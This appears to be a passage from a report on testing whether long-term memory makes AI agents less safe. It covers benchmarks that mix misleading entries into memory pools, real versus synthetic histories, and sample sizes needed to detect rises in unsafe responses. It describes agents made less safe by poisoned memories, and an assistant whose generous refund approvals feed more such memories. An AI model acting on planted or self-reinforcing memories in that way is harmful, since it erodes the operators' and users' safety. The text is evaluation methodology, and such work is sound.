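Few operators want to wait six months for a result, so most experiments use invented histories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives agents pools of memories that mix harmless and misleading entries, and reports that safety falls substantially. This shows that such pools can make agents less safe, but not how often ordinary work would produce one. Inventing a good history still takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues spent at least 12 hours designing each of their 15 conversations, which covered one to three months apiece.

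*Remembering More, Risking More* allows a rough comparison of synthetic and real histories, because it used both. Language models wrote the records of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, about 4,000 interactions each, while the Enron e-mails were real. The rates of unsafe responses were lower with the real e-mails, but they still rose as memory grew, and the kinds of memory ranked in the same order. Synthetic histories may therefore be good enough for comparing designs but poor at predicting how often unsafe responses will occur.

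Even the real e-mails were a fixed stream, so nothing the agent did in one week changed what arrived the next. In an office, an assistant that approves one generous refund may receive more refund requests and save more memories of approving them. Mallen's argument, made for Redwood Research, is about such chains of memories. When the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, the upward trend mostly remained, which suggests that content matters more than order. But shuffling can't show what happens when the agent's actions change what arrives.

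An operator could build both stores from one log of real work, keeping everything in the full store and applying the limits in the other. This makes the comparison fair, but both stores then reflect the behaviour of the assistant that did the work. Running two assistants side by side for six months would let each develop its own history, but they would soon be doing different work. It seems most sensible to use the log first and then run a smaller side-by-side trial. Either way, the full store keeps memories past their expiry date, so the operator needs a justification for this under data protection law.

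### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose the fresh assistant does something unsafe in 5% of runs and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. The number of runs for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 runs per version and 1,290 in all.

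| Change to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 20% | 70 |
| From 5% to 10% | 430 |
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

Many published tests are much smaller. *Remembering More, Risking More* also tested coding assistants on 20 tasks each, and reports that GPT-5.4 had two failures (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on another. That difference could easily be chance.

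The 430 runs also have to be independent, and runs that share a store aren't. If one assistant saved a bad lesson in its second month, all 430 runs would repeat it, and the result would reflect that history rather than full memory in general. If the operator instead does 43 runs on each of several histories, and runs on the same history have a correlation of only 0.05, the formula's answer has to be multiplied by 1 + 42 × 0.05 = 3.1. That means about 1,330 runs per version, spread over 31 different histories. Producing 31 histories of several months each would be much harder than doing the runs.

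It also takes more runs to show that the limited assistant is as safe as the fresh one. Finding no difference in 430 runs isn't enough, because chance could hide a small one. If both really fail 5% of the time, showing that the limited assistant is at most two percentage points worse takes nearly 1,500 independent runs of each.

Forgetting is most useful against rare discoveries, which are also the hardest to test for. Detecting a rise from one unsafe run in 100,000 to two would take about 2.4 million runs per version. For harm that rare, an operator has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the assistant can combine the planted pairs of memories and whether anything it learned is still there after day 50.
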